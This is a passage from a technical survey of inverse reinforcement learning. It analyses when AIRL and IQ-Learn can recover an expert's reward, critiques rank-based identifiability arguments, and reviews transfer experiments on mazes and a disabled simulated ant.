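Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different replacement for decomposability. They average the dynamics over the expert's policy, which gives a matrix P with entries P(s'|s) = Σ_a π_E(a|s) P(s'|s,a). With I as the identity matrix, they require P − I to have rank |S| − 1. To show that decomposability is not enough, they offer three states with the averaged matrix

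| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 leads to all three states, so they are all linked. But P − I has rank 1, and the condition requires rank 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward here.

Whether they are right depends on the actions, and two environments with different actions can have this same averaged matrix. In the first, state 2 has three deterministic actions, one for each destination, and the expert chooses them equally often. By the separation argument, Δ must then be the same at all three destinations, so AIRL's exact solution is the true reward plus a constant. In the second, state 2 has a single action with a random outcome, and the choice of action does not matter in the outer states either. The expert's behaviour is then the same under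 every state-only reward, so no method can recover the true one.

The error enters when Zhang and colleagues average over actions. In the notation used above, a reward error δ is consistent with the expert's behaviour only if some potential error Δ satisfies δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a] for *every* action. Comparing these equations across actions is what narrows down Δ. Averaging them leaves only

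δ(s) = Δ(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s) Δ(s').

For any γ below 1, this equation has a solution Δ for every reward error δ, so it rules out no errors. Zhang and colleagues derive a constant potential by setting δ to zero and letting γ approach 1. But δ is unknown, so setting it to zero assumes what they need to prove.

The rank of P − I equals |S| − 1 when the expert eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. The examples show that this is not necessarily connected to whether the expert's choices reveal the reward. The last column of the table applies Cao and colleagues' condition.

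| Environment | All states linked? | Rank condition met? | State-only reward determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States A, B and C | No | Yes | No |
| State 2 for certain, or a gamble between 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next state uniformly random, whatever the action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Middle state with three deterministic actions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Middle state with one random action | Yes | No | No |

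Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later called the rank condition both necessary and sufficient, and argued that large environments almost always meet it. They drew each row of P uniformly at random from all probability distributions over next states. They proved that as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. But any P whose entries are all positive meets the condition, whatever its size. This includes the uniformly random environment, in which the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about a state-only reward. The result therefore does not support their conclusion that AIRL's poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train the policy rather than from AIRL itself.

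## Tests of AIRL rewards in changed environments

To test whether a learned reward transfers, researchers learn it in one environment, change the dynamics, train a new agent on the learned reward and measure that agent's return under the true reward. Fu and colleagues ran this test on three tasks. In each, they trained the expert on the true reward, then ran AIRL without giving it that reward.

### Random tabular problems

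The smallest task had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but returned a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed the soft-optimal policy for each reward. The policy for the state-only reward did as well as the one for the true reward, while the policy for the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

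The true reward here depends only on the state, as the theory requires, and the dynamics almost certainly make it identifiable. Each state allows three comparisons between actions, so the expert's choices give 48 equations for the 15 unknown differences in potential between states. With random coefficients, such a system almost always determines the unknowns.

But the theorem about g and h assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover random outcomes. In the 90% example, random outcomes led AIRL to understate the difference in reward between the states. Fu and colleagues show the match as a colour plot and give no numerical measure of error, so a modest understatement could go unnoticed. When only one state is rewarded, a reward that is too small still leads an agent to that state.

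### The maze and the ant

In the second task, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. The third task uses the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that has to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) explains that disabling a leg makes its joints about 150 times harder to move.

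Fu and colleagues trained all the agents with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which improves a policy in small steps using fresh experience, and averaged each score over five runs. In the table, the maze scores for AIRL and the true reward come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, and the ant score for state-action AIRL comes from Wizwand's *Transfer Learning on Ant Disabled Morphology (test)*. Every entry on the two leaderboards dates from 2017.

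| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory classifier, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory classifier, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, agents trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the state-action reward scored about the same as the policy GAIL had learned in the old maze, even though they had trained in the new one. This fits the theory, since an agent trained on the expert's soft advantage repeats the expert's old policy. Fu and colleagues report that these agents tried to take the old route, which the wall now blocked.

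The intact ant had run sideways, but the ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It reached 41% of the score TRPO achieved with the true reward. The ant did not move forwards under any of the alternatives.

The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the clearest evidence for the state-only restriction, because both agents could train in the changed environment, while GAIL's policy could not. The trajectory classifier had already failed to imitate the expert in the original tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about the form of the reward.

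Restricting the reward to a function of the state lowered AIRL's scores in the original environments. On a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward. On the ant, it scored 1,089 and 1,239. The standard rewards for these robots include a penalty for large joint forces, which a function of the state alone cannot express exactly. The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state therefore holds only approximately in the ant test.

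The simulated physics is deterministic, as the theorem requires, but the condition on linked states is less certain. Fu and colleagues say that all their environments satisfy it. A moving body need not, if its state consists of a position and a velocity. Suppose the simulator first updates the velocity and then moves the body at the new velocity for one time step. Subtracting that movement from the new position always gives the old position, whatever the action. Two states that share a predecessor must then have the same previous position, so no chain of links can join states with different ones. AIRL's exact solution could contain the error

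w(previous position) − γw(current position)

for any function w. Moving the wall would not expose this error, because the relation between position and velocity stays the same and the error remains potential shaping. A reward can therefore transfer in such a maze even where the recovery theorem does not apply.

The maze test also depends on states that the expert had no reason to visit. The expert's behaviour on the left side of the maze does not determine the reward on the right. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h, so the learned reward on the right depends partly on g being linear.

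### Attempts to reproduce the results

Zhang and colleagues list seven papers from 2018 to 2022 that report weak imitation by AIRL. In one of them, Ni and colleagues reimplemented AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. They trained it with up to 16 demonstrations on each of four simulated robots. Even after extensive tuning, this version reached at most 19% of the expert's return on one robot and at most 1% on the other three.

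They also trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards without changing the environment. On the running robot, AIRL's reward produced −3% of the expert's return and f-IRL's produced 102%. This check is useful before any test of transfer, but passing it doesn't show that a reward will transfer, since the logarithm of the expert's policy, used as a reward, would pass too.

On the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues report 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for a maximum entropy method. Their figures for AIRL (130.3) and the true reward (315.5) are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, so they do not look like an independent replication. For GAIL they report −29.9, but Fu and colleagues give that figure for the maze and −58.8 for the ant.

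Arnob also combined AIRL with SAC, but got better imitation results. He tried four ways of training the policy and found that using the state-only g directly as its reward worked best, although he compared them with only one random seed. The resulting agents matched or beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic on four standard tasks. They reached the goal in the changed maze, with large differences between runs, but failed on the disabled ant.

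That failure is hard to interpret because Arnob continued training the old policy instead of training a new one, and he notes that such a policy explores little. Starting maze episodes from varied points along the expert's path improved the results and made them more consistent, which suggests that poor exploration was part of the problem.

When Arnob trained SAC on the true reward, it scored 1,089 on the disabled ant, compared with 315.5 for TRPO in the original experiment. If the two versions of the task match, the AIRL agent's original score of 130.3 is 12% of what an agent could achieve with the true reward, rather than the 41% calculated from TRPO's score.

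*oIRL* (2020) reports AIRL scores for two other altered ants, but for policies that were not retrained. With one leg shortened, AIRL's policy scored 134.3, or 40% of the 335.4 that an agent achieved with the true reward. With all the legs doubled in length, it scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. A policy can evidently still partly work on some altered robots without being retrained on a learned reward, so a score of about 40% is weak evidence that the reward transfers unless researchers also test the old policy on the same robot.

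### PPO or soft actor-critic

Zhang and colleagues accept that AIRL with SAC transfers poorly, but they attribute this to SAC. They propose learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like TRPO, learns only from data collected by the current policy, and then training the new agent with SAC.

The tests covered five pairs of environments, with five random seeds each. Three pairs were mazes, including one with several barriers, and two were ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with PPO and reused with SAC came close to the true reward in all five pairs. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new agent. The results also held for rewards saved at different points late in training, after at least 4 million steps in the mazes and 9 million on the ant.

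For imitation alone, Zhang and colleagues recommend SAC. When they updated the policy several times after each discriminator update, SAC came close to the expert on four standard robots and learned faster than PPO. This conflicts with Ni and colleagues' near-zero scores, but the two groups trained differently, and Zhang and colleagues used a million recorded steps of expert behaviour.

Their explanation for the poor transfer is a theorem. It assumes an expert who is optimal without an entropy bonus, so the expert's Q-function satisfies

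Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[Q(s',a')].

The learner has a bonus of weight α, and its Q-function under the learned reward r' satisfies

Q'(s,a) = r'(s) + γE[Q'(s',a') − α log π(a'|s')].

If Q' equals Q minus some function u(s), subtracting one equation from the other gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s')] − u(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')].

The last term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAC cannot separate the reward from the dynamics. But the term arises only because the expert and the learner have different objectives. If the expert had the same bonus, −α log π would appear in both equations and cancel, leaving only shaping. Zhang and colleagues did train the experts with SAC in their imitation experiments.

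With a finite set of actions, the theorem's assumptions are also nearly incompatible. An expert without a bonus takes only the best actions, while a learner with a bonus gives every action some probability. Their policies can match only if all actions are equally good in every state. Both then choose uniformly, and the extra term is a harmless constant, −γα log|A|. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a documentation page for the imitation software library, also uses PPO and requires a stochastic expert.

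PPO does not remove the entropy bonus either. AIRL's usual reward for the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus of weight 1, and SAC adds a second one. In the two-state example, a second bonus of weight 0.2 changes the solution only slightly. The learned reward is 1.04 higher in state 2 than in state 1, compared with a true difference of 1, and the learner takes action 2 with probability 0.606 instead of 0.622. An error this small would not explain a complete failure to transfer.

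The paper leaves unclear which policy π denotes in f − log π, the reward that the algorithm gives the new agent. If π were the old policy, this reward would be zero at an exact saddle point. If π is the policy being trained, the agent maximises f plus entropy, as intended in AIRL's theory.

### The random-matrix analysis

In a second paper, Zhang and colleagues report the same comparison but explain it differently. They argue that algorithms that reuse old experience must weight each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that took it. These ratios make the updates noisier, and they suggest that the noise spoils the reward. But standard SAC does not use such ratios, and neither does the update that Arnob writes out. The experiments are evidence that PPO learned more transferable rewards in these tasks, but neither explanation accounts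 for the difference.

The second paper's argument against the algorithm also depends on the rank condition, which does not determine whether the expert's choices reveal the reward. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states confirmed that random transition probabilities keep all but one of the singular values of P − I close to 1. When Zhang and colleagues added barriers by setting some transition probabilities to zero, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers widened.

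Real mazes differ more fundamentally from this model because an agent can move only to nearby places. Suppose an agent on a 50-by-50 grid moves in each of four directions with probability 1/4 and stays put when an edge blocks it. This environment also has 2,500 states, but its smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.001. The rank condition still holds, but by a very small margin.

### Interpreting the scores

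An agent may get a low return in a changed environment because of how it was trained, even if the learned reward is correct. On the disabled ant, training on the true reward gave a return of 315.5 with one algorithm and 1,089 with another. A fair test therefore compares an agent trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward, using the same algorithm and the same amount of training.

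A high return does not prove that a reward is correct either. In the two-state example, the family of rewards that fit the expert includes one with δ = 3, which assigns 0 and −1 to actions 1 and 2 in state 1, and 3 and 2 in state 2. After the swap, an agent trained on this incorrect reward takes action 1 with probability 0.92 and earns a true return of 0.92 from state 1. The expert, which follows the true reward, earns only 0.62 because it chooses more randomly.

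A different change exposes the error, one in which the actions keep their original destinations but reach them only 75% of the time. The expert still favours action 2, with probability 0.56. The agent trained on the wrong reward favours action 1 with the same probability, because the less reliable route to state 2 no longer makes up for the immediate penalty on action 2. In simulations, where researchers know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly, as Fu and colleagues did in the 16-state problem, instead of relying on a test that happens to expose the error.

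## IQ-Learn: reward and policy from one soft Q-function

GAIL and AIRL both train a policy against a classifier, which is often unstable. Garg and colleagues designed IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) to avoid this adversarial training. It learns a single soft Q-function and calculates both a policy and a reward from it. With unlimited data and a weak enough penalty, the policy is the same as the expert's. The reward is one member of the behaviour-equivalent family, and the penalty alone determines which one.

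### The inverse soft Bellman operator

The soft Bellman equation normally turns a reward into a Q-function. IQ-Learn uses it in the other direction. For a policy π and any function Q(s,a), let

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ],

which is the average of Q under π plus the entropy of π's choice. The inverse soft Bellman operator T^π is then

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

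IQ-Learn recovers the immediate reward by subtracting the discounted future value from Q. In the two-state example, the true soft Q-value for action 2 in state 1 is 1.474. The action leads to state 2, where the soft value is 2.948. Discounting halves this to 1.474, so the subtraction gives 0, which is the true reward.

For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function. Let P^π be the matrix that averages a function of state and action over the next state and the policy's next action. The definition of T^π rearranges to

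r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π).

Because P^π only takes averages and γ is below 1, the matrix I − γP^π has an inverse, so

Q = log π + (I − γP^π)^(−1) (r − log π).

An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards without missing any reward or counting one twice. The correspondence provides no information about which reward the expert had.

### From two unknowns to one

The starting point is the same regularised problem that Ho and Ermon analysed,

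max over r, min over π of { E_ρ_E[r] − E_ρ_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }.

Garg and colleagues consider penalties of the form ψ(r) = E_ρ_E[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function of a single number. Subtracting this penalty from the expert's expected reward, E_ρ_E[r], leaves E_ρ_E[φ(r)].

Next they substitute r = T^π Q. The learner's average reward plus its entropy becomes the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s') over the learner's own occupancy. By the flow identity, this depends only on the starting states, so the objective is

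J(π,Q) = E_ρ_E[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')] ) ] − (1−γ) E_p₀[V^π(s₀)].

The average over the learner's experience has disappeared, and the policy now enters only through V^π.

The best policy for a given Q has a closed form. Write V_Q(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) and π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V_Q(s)). A short calculation gives

V^π(s) = V_Q(s) − KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_Q(·|s) ),

so π_Q makes V^π as large as possible in every state at once. If φ never decreases, a larger V^π lowers both terms of J, and π_Q is the minimising policy. Substituting it leaves an objective in Q alone:

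J*(Q) = E_ρ_E[φ(r_Q(s,a))] − (1−γ) E_p₀[V_Q(s₀)], with r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V_Q(s')|s,a].

This objective is concave in Q when φ is non-decreasing. V_Q is a log-sum-exp, so it is convex in Q, which makes both −V_Q and r_Q concave. φ(r_Q) is also concave, because φ is concave and non-decreasing.

Garg and colleagues mostly use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. This function increases only up to x = 2α, so the argument fails for Q-functions with rewards above 2α, where J* can curve upwards. They address this by showing that, for any policy, the best reward never exceeds 2α.

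Treating the reward r as the variable also shows that the exact problem remains easy. The objective is then E_ρ_E[φ(r)] minus the best soft return under r. That return is the maximum of many functions linear in r, so it is convex, and the objective is concave in r whether or not φ decreases. The map from Q to r_Q is smooth and one-to-one, and its derivative, I − γP^π with π = π_Q, is invertible. J* therefore has no stationary point except the one corresponding to the maximum in r.

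### A likelihood plus a penalty

Without the penalty, φ(x) = x. The flow identity holds for the expert's occupancy as well as the learner's, so the term for the starting states equals E_ρ_E[V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s')]. Subtracting it from the expert's average reward gives

E_ρ_E[Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s')] − E_ρ_E[V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s')] = E_ρ_E[Q(s,a) − V_Q(s)] = E_ρ_E[log π_Q(a|s)].

This is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is also the objective of behavioural cloning. The dynamics have cancelled out. With the quadratic penalty, IQ-Learn maximises

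J*(Q) = E_ρ_E[log π_Q(a|s)] − (1/(4α)) E_ρ_E[r_Q(s,a)²].

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form with a policy and a state value as the variables. The weight on the squared term is then the entropy weight λ, up to a constant factor, and setting λ to zero gives plain maximum likelihood. Lowering λ is equivalent to raising α, because dividing every reward by λ turns a problem with entropy weight λ into one with entropy weight 1 and α/λ in place of α.

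Adding any function c(s) to Q(s,a) raises V_Q(s) by the same c(s). Their difference, which is the log of the policy, stays the same, and so does the likelihood. The reward changes by

c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a],

which is potential shaping. The likelihood is therefore flat in |S| directions, one for each free number in Cao and colleagues' theorem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about the likelihood of any soft-optimal model, and notes that the pair Q = log π_E and V = 0 is already a maximiser.

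The likelihood therefore determines the policy, although at a finite α the penalty also changes it slightly. As Kang points out, only the penalty selects among the rewards that produce that policy. The dynamics enter only through the penalty, because computing r_Q requires the value of the next state.

### A unique optimum

This may seem to conflict with a theorem of Garg and colleagues. They prove that for a strongly convex penalty, the problem has exactly one saddle point in policies and rewards, and exactly one in policies and Q-functions. They describe the resulting reward as meaningful and suitable for inverse reinforcement learning.

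The theorem is correct, but the uniqueness comes from the curvature of the penalty. The expert's true reward affects the objective only through ρ_E. In the two-state example, an expert with the true reward, one with a taste for action 2 and one with an aversion to state 2 all produce the same ρ_E, so IQ-Learn returns the same reward for all three, and that reward can match at most one of theirs.

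Uniqueness also holds only for the states and actions the expert visits, because the penalty is an average over ρ_E. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability, so with unlimited data the only states excluded are those that no sequence of actions can reach from the start. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, for continuous states and actions with a fixed starting distribution and dynamics, behaviour identifies a reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the expert.

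### The reward under a squared penalty

The quadratic penalty is simple enough to solve for the reward. Hold the learner's occupancy ρ fixed. The reward at each state-action pair then maximises

ρ_E ( r − r²/(4α) ) − ρ r.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E(1 − r/(2α)) = ρ, so

r*(s,a) = 2α ( ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a) ) / ρ_E(s,a).

The reward is positive where the learner goes less often than the expert and negative where it goes more often. Substituting r* back into the objective gives α times the χ²-divergence, Σ (ρ_E − ρ)²/ρ_E, so the learner's policy minimises

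αχ²(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π).

If the learner matched the expert exactly, r* would be zero everywhere. The soft-optimal policy for a zero reward is the most random one available, so the learner cannot match the expert exactly at any finite α unless the expert is that random. The same holds for GAIL with a positive entropy weight.

The error is always in the direction of more randomness. Copying the expert would score −H(π_E), and the solution π* does at least as well, so αχ² − H(π*) is at most −H(π_E). Rearranged, this is

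H(π*) ≥ H(π_E) + αχ²(ρ_π*, ρ_E).

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the saddle-point policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it. Since no policy's entropy exceeds log|A|, the inequality limits the χ²-divergence to at most (log|A| − H(π_E))/α, which approaches zero as α grows. Their experiments used entropy weights between 0.0001 and 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying α by 100 to 10,000, so the excess randomness in the exact solution should have been small.

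The formula also gives a very negative reward where ρ_E is tiny and the learner visits more often than the expert. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) bounds the reward by also averaging the penalty over the learner's data, but π_Q then no longer solves the inner problem.

### The smallest reward that fits

Multiplying r* by ρ_E gives ρ_E r* = 2α(ρ_E − ρ), which is a multiple of the difference between two occupancies. The flow identity implies that a shaping term has the same average under every occupancy. For any function w of the state, therefore,

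E_ρ_E[ r*(s,a) · ( w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] ) ] = 0.

Now add some shaping F(s,a) to r* and compute the mean square of the sum. The cross-term is zero, so

E_ρ_E[(r* + F)²] = E_ρ_E[r*²] + E_ρ_E[F²].

Shaping r* can only increase its mean square, weighted by ρ_E, so r* has the smallest mean square of all the rewards that make the learner's policy soft-optimal. This holds exactly for every α. As α grows, the learner's policy tends to the expert's, and r* tends to r₀, the reward with the smallest mean square among those that make the expert soft-optimal.

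Belomestny and colleagues deliberately choose the same reward, at least when episodes start from the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. They start from log π_E and remove its projection onto the space of shaping terms, as a regression removes the part of a variable that other variables explain. They show that the shaping term built from w has a root mean square at least 1−γ times that of w, so only one w minimizes what is left. They also find that the projection amplifies errors in the estimated policy by at most a logarithmic factor. IQ-Learn with a large α therefore has the same target as fitting the policy first and then solving a least-squares problem.

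Skalse and Abate prove that each class of rewards equivalent under shaping and S'-redistribution has a unique member of smallest weighted norm, and they use such members to compare rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards as the smallest norm their difference can have after shaping.

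Nothing about an expert makes the smallest reward the most likely one. IQ-Learn is right if the true reward satisfies the zero-average condition above, up to a constant. That condition imposes |S| − 1 separate equations on the expert's reward, and they change with the dynamics and the starting distribution.

### The reward hidden in GAIL

The same r₀ appears in GAIL. Among the divergences that Garg and colleagues list is the Jensen–Shannon version, with φ(x) = log(2 − e^(−x)) and the reward

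log( (1 + ρ_E/ρ)/2 ).

This is GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D*), minus log 2. GAIL with an entropy weight of 1 and IQ-Learn with this φ therefore have the same solution when solved exactly, although GAIL uses a classifier and IQ-Learn uses a Q-function.

With a small entropy weight λ, GAIL's learner nearly matches the expert and its reward is nearly constant. But the learner is still soft-optimal for that reward at weight λ, and so it is soft-optimal at weight 1 for the reward divided by λ. Write ρ = ρ_E(1 − ε), where ε(s,a) is small. To first order, −log(1 − D*) is log 2 + ε/2, and dividing by λ gives

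(log 2)/λ + (ρ_E − ρ)/(2λρ_E).

The second term has the form of r* with α = 1/(4λ). As λ shrinks, this term becomes orthogonal to every shaping term and its soft-optimal policy tends to the expert's, so the term converges to r₀. The constant (log 2)/λ grows without bound but does not affect behaviour in a task that never ends.

A GAIL discriminator trained with a small entropy bonus therefore contains a reward, in differences that are proportional to λ and are zero when λ = 0. That reward carries no more information about the expert than the policy does, because we can calculate r₀ from π_E, the dynamics and the starting distribution.

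The result does not depend on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the two distributions nearly match, every f-divergence with a smooth f and positive curvature at 1 is proportional to the χ²-divergence. The reverse KL and the squared Hellinger distance, which Garg and colleagues also list, therefore lead to r₀ in the same way. Garg and colleagues observe that different divergences have different saddle points. This is true at any fixed penalty weight, but the rewards converge, up to constants, as the penalty weakens.

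### The two-state example

Suppose episodes in the two-state example start from the expert's stationary distribution. The expert is then in state 2 with probability 0.622 at every step, and it takes action 2 with the same probability in either state. The current state and action are therefore independent, and each has variance 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235.

Every reward that fits the expert gives a bonus of δ for being in state 2 and (1−δ)/2 for moving there, plus a constant. The best constant makes the mean reward zero, and the mean square is then

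0.235 [ δ² + (1−δ)²/4 ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2δ = (1−δ)/2, so δ = 0.2. r₀ adds 0.2 for being in state 2 and 0.4 for moving to it, whereas the true reward adds 1 and 0.

The two bonuses together must produce log-odds of 0.5 in favour of action 2. The bonus for the move counts in full, while the bonus for being in state 2 arrives one step later and counts half. Because the penalty squares each bonus, it is smallest when both are used and the move bonus is larger. The move bonus is therefore 0.4 and the state bonus 0.2, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

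The table compares r₀ with the rewards IQ-Learn returns at finite α. The mean squares exclude the mean reward. At α = 1, the figures for the bonuses and for action 2 are averages of values that differ slightly between states and actions.

| Reward | Bonus for being in state 2 | Bonus for moving to state 2 | Mean square | Probability of action 2 before the swap | Probability of action 2 after the swap |
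|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Taste for action 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| IQ-Learn, α → ∞ (r₀) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.622 | 0.574 |
| IQ-Learn, α = 10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.043 | 0.618 | 0.572 |
| IQ-Learn, α = 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.024 | 0.589 | 0.554 |

The true reward has five times the mean square of r₀, so it incurs a larger penalty. At α = 10, the Q-function for the true rewards of 0 and 1 scores −0.678 on IQ-Learn's objective. Even Q = log π_E scores higher, at −0.675, and r₀ scores −0.664. An optimiser that started at the true reward's Q-function would therefore move away from it.

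After the swap, an agent trained on r₀ still favours action 2, taking it with probability 0.574, compared with the expert's 0.3775. Its true return from state 1 is 0.43, which is worse than choosing actions at random. The return is slightly better than that from AIRL's unrestricted score because r₀ gives state 2 some credit.

Changing the discount factor does not fix this. For a general γ, the same calculation gives a bonus of γ²/(1+γ²) for being in state 2 and γ/(1+γ²) for moving there. After the swap, the log-odds of action 2 are γ(1−γ²)/(1+γ²), which is positive for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent takes action 2 with probability about 0.50, whereas the expert would take it with probability 0.27.

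The inferred reward also depends on where episodes start, although the expert's preferences do not. If every episode starts in state 1, the bonuses are 0.22 for being in state 2 and 0.39 for moving there. If every episode starts in state 2, they are 0.28 and 0.36. The starting distribution changes ρ_E, and therefore the weights in the mean square.

### Dependence on the dynamics

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that "our recovered rewards depend on the environment dynamics", which prevents straightforward use of the rewards for transfer. In the two-state example, if IQ-Learn were trained on the same expert after the swap instead of before it, it would assign the bonus of 0.4 to action 1, because that action would then lead to state 2. The two inferred rewards favor different actions, although the expert is indifferent to both.

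IQ-Learn recommends calculating the reward for each transition as Q(s,a) − γV(s'), where s' is the state the agent actually reaches. In the limit of large α, this reward is log π_E(a|s) plus potential shaping. Like AIRL's unrestricted score, it therefore makes a retrained agent repeat the expert's old policy under any dynamics. The way someone stores the reward thus changes the prediction, and both versions are wrong here.

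A variant of IQ-Learn produces rewards that depend only on the state. Garg and colleagues keep the expert's states in the term E_ρ_E[φ(r_Q)] but draw the actions from the learner's current policy, which they hold fixed during each update. At a fixed point, the learner's action probabilities cancel from the equation for the reward. Writing d(s) for the share of time spent in each state, the quadratic penalty gives

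r(s) = 2α ( 1 − d_π(s)/d_E(s) ).

The variant needs no record of the expert's actions. If φ is non-decreasing, the divergence between the expert's and learner's state shares, minus the learner's entropy, provably does not increase in any round of an idealised version.

In the two-state example, this variant recovers the true bonus for state 2 as α grows. The learner's state shares approach the expert's, and if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward, no other policy that is soft-optimal for a state-only reward has those shares, by the argument used for f-IRL. The only state-only rewards that fit this policy give state 2 a bonus of 1, so an agent trained on the recovered reward behaves as the expert would after the swap. As with AIRL and f-IRL, the reward is identified because it is restricted to states, and this restriction produces the same error if the expert simply likes action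 2.

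## IQ-Learn with sampled data, and its successors

IQ-Learn's exact objective uses the average soft value of the starting states and the expected soft value of the state that follows each action. A finite dataset contains only samples of these states, and the choice of samples affects which reward the algorithm returns.

### The value of the starting states

A few demonstrations contain only a few starting states. Garg and colleagues found that V overfitted to these states, so they used the flow identity to replace (1−γ)E_p₀[V(s₀)] with an average of V(s) − γV(s') over other transitions. When the learner can interact with the environment, half of these transitions come from a replay buffer, which stores its past experience, and half come from the expert.

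The identity holds for any mixture of policies, provided that a transition at time t has weight γ^t. If a program instead samples long episodes uniformly, V(s) and V(s') have nearly the same average, so the estimate becomes 1−γ times the average value of all the states in the sample. As Al-Hafez and colleagues point out, this treats every state the learner visits as a starting state. In its likelihood form, the objective then gains the term

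½(1−γ) ( E_expert[V(s)] − E_buffer[V(s)] ).

The extra term rewards raising V in states that make up a larger share of the expert's data than of the buffer. It is zero if the shares match, but they usually don't when the buffer still holds early experience. With this term, adding a function of the state to Q changes the objective even without the penalty, so the learned reward depends partly on the learner's history.

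A small mismatch matters most when the penalty is weak. Suppose the buffer's share of state 2 in the two-state example is one percentage point below the expert's. The true bonus for being in state 2 is 1. At α = 100, the learned bonus rises from 0.2 to about 1.9, but the policy barely changes.

Without practice, Garg and colleagues use only the expert's transitions. The same samples then appear in both parts of the objective and cancel exactly, whatever their weights. This leaves behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the implied reward:

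average over the record of { log π_Q(a|s) − (1/(4α)) [Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s')]² }.

Garg and colleagues tested the effect of the next-state term on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with one demonstration. Training was stable at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0 it became unstable and returns decayed. The term can therefore improve imitation when data are scarce.

### The penalty computed from one next state

The exact penalty squares r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V_Q(s')|s,a]. A record usually contains only one next state for each visit to a state-action pair, so the program squares X = Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s') instead. The mean of X is r_Q(s,a). Because Q(s,a) is fixed, the variance of X is γ² times the variance of V_Q(s'). The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

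E[X²|s,a] = r_Q(s,a)² + γ² Var(V_Q(s')|s,a).

Kang proves the same identity for the squared error of the soft Bellman equation and notes that more data does not remove the extra term. The term vanishes if transitions are deterministic, or if V_Q is the same in every state an action can lead to. Otherwise it favours Q-functions whose values differ little between possible next states.

When actions in the two-state example reach their intended states 90% of the time, the exact penalty selects a bonus of 0.136 for being in state 2 as α grows, and the sampled penalty selects 0.126. The true bonus is 1, so this bias is small compared with the exact penalty's own error. The bias can be much larger when γ is close to 1, because differences in value can then far exceed single-step rewards.

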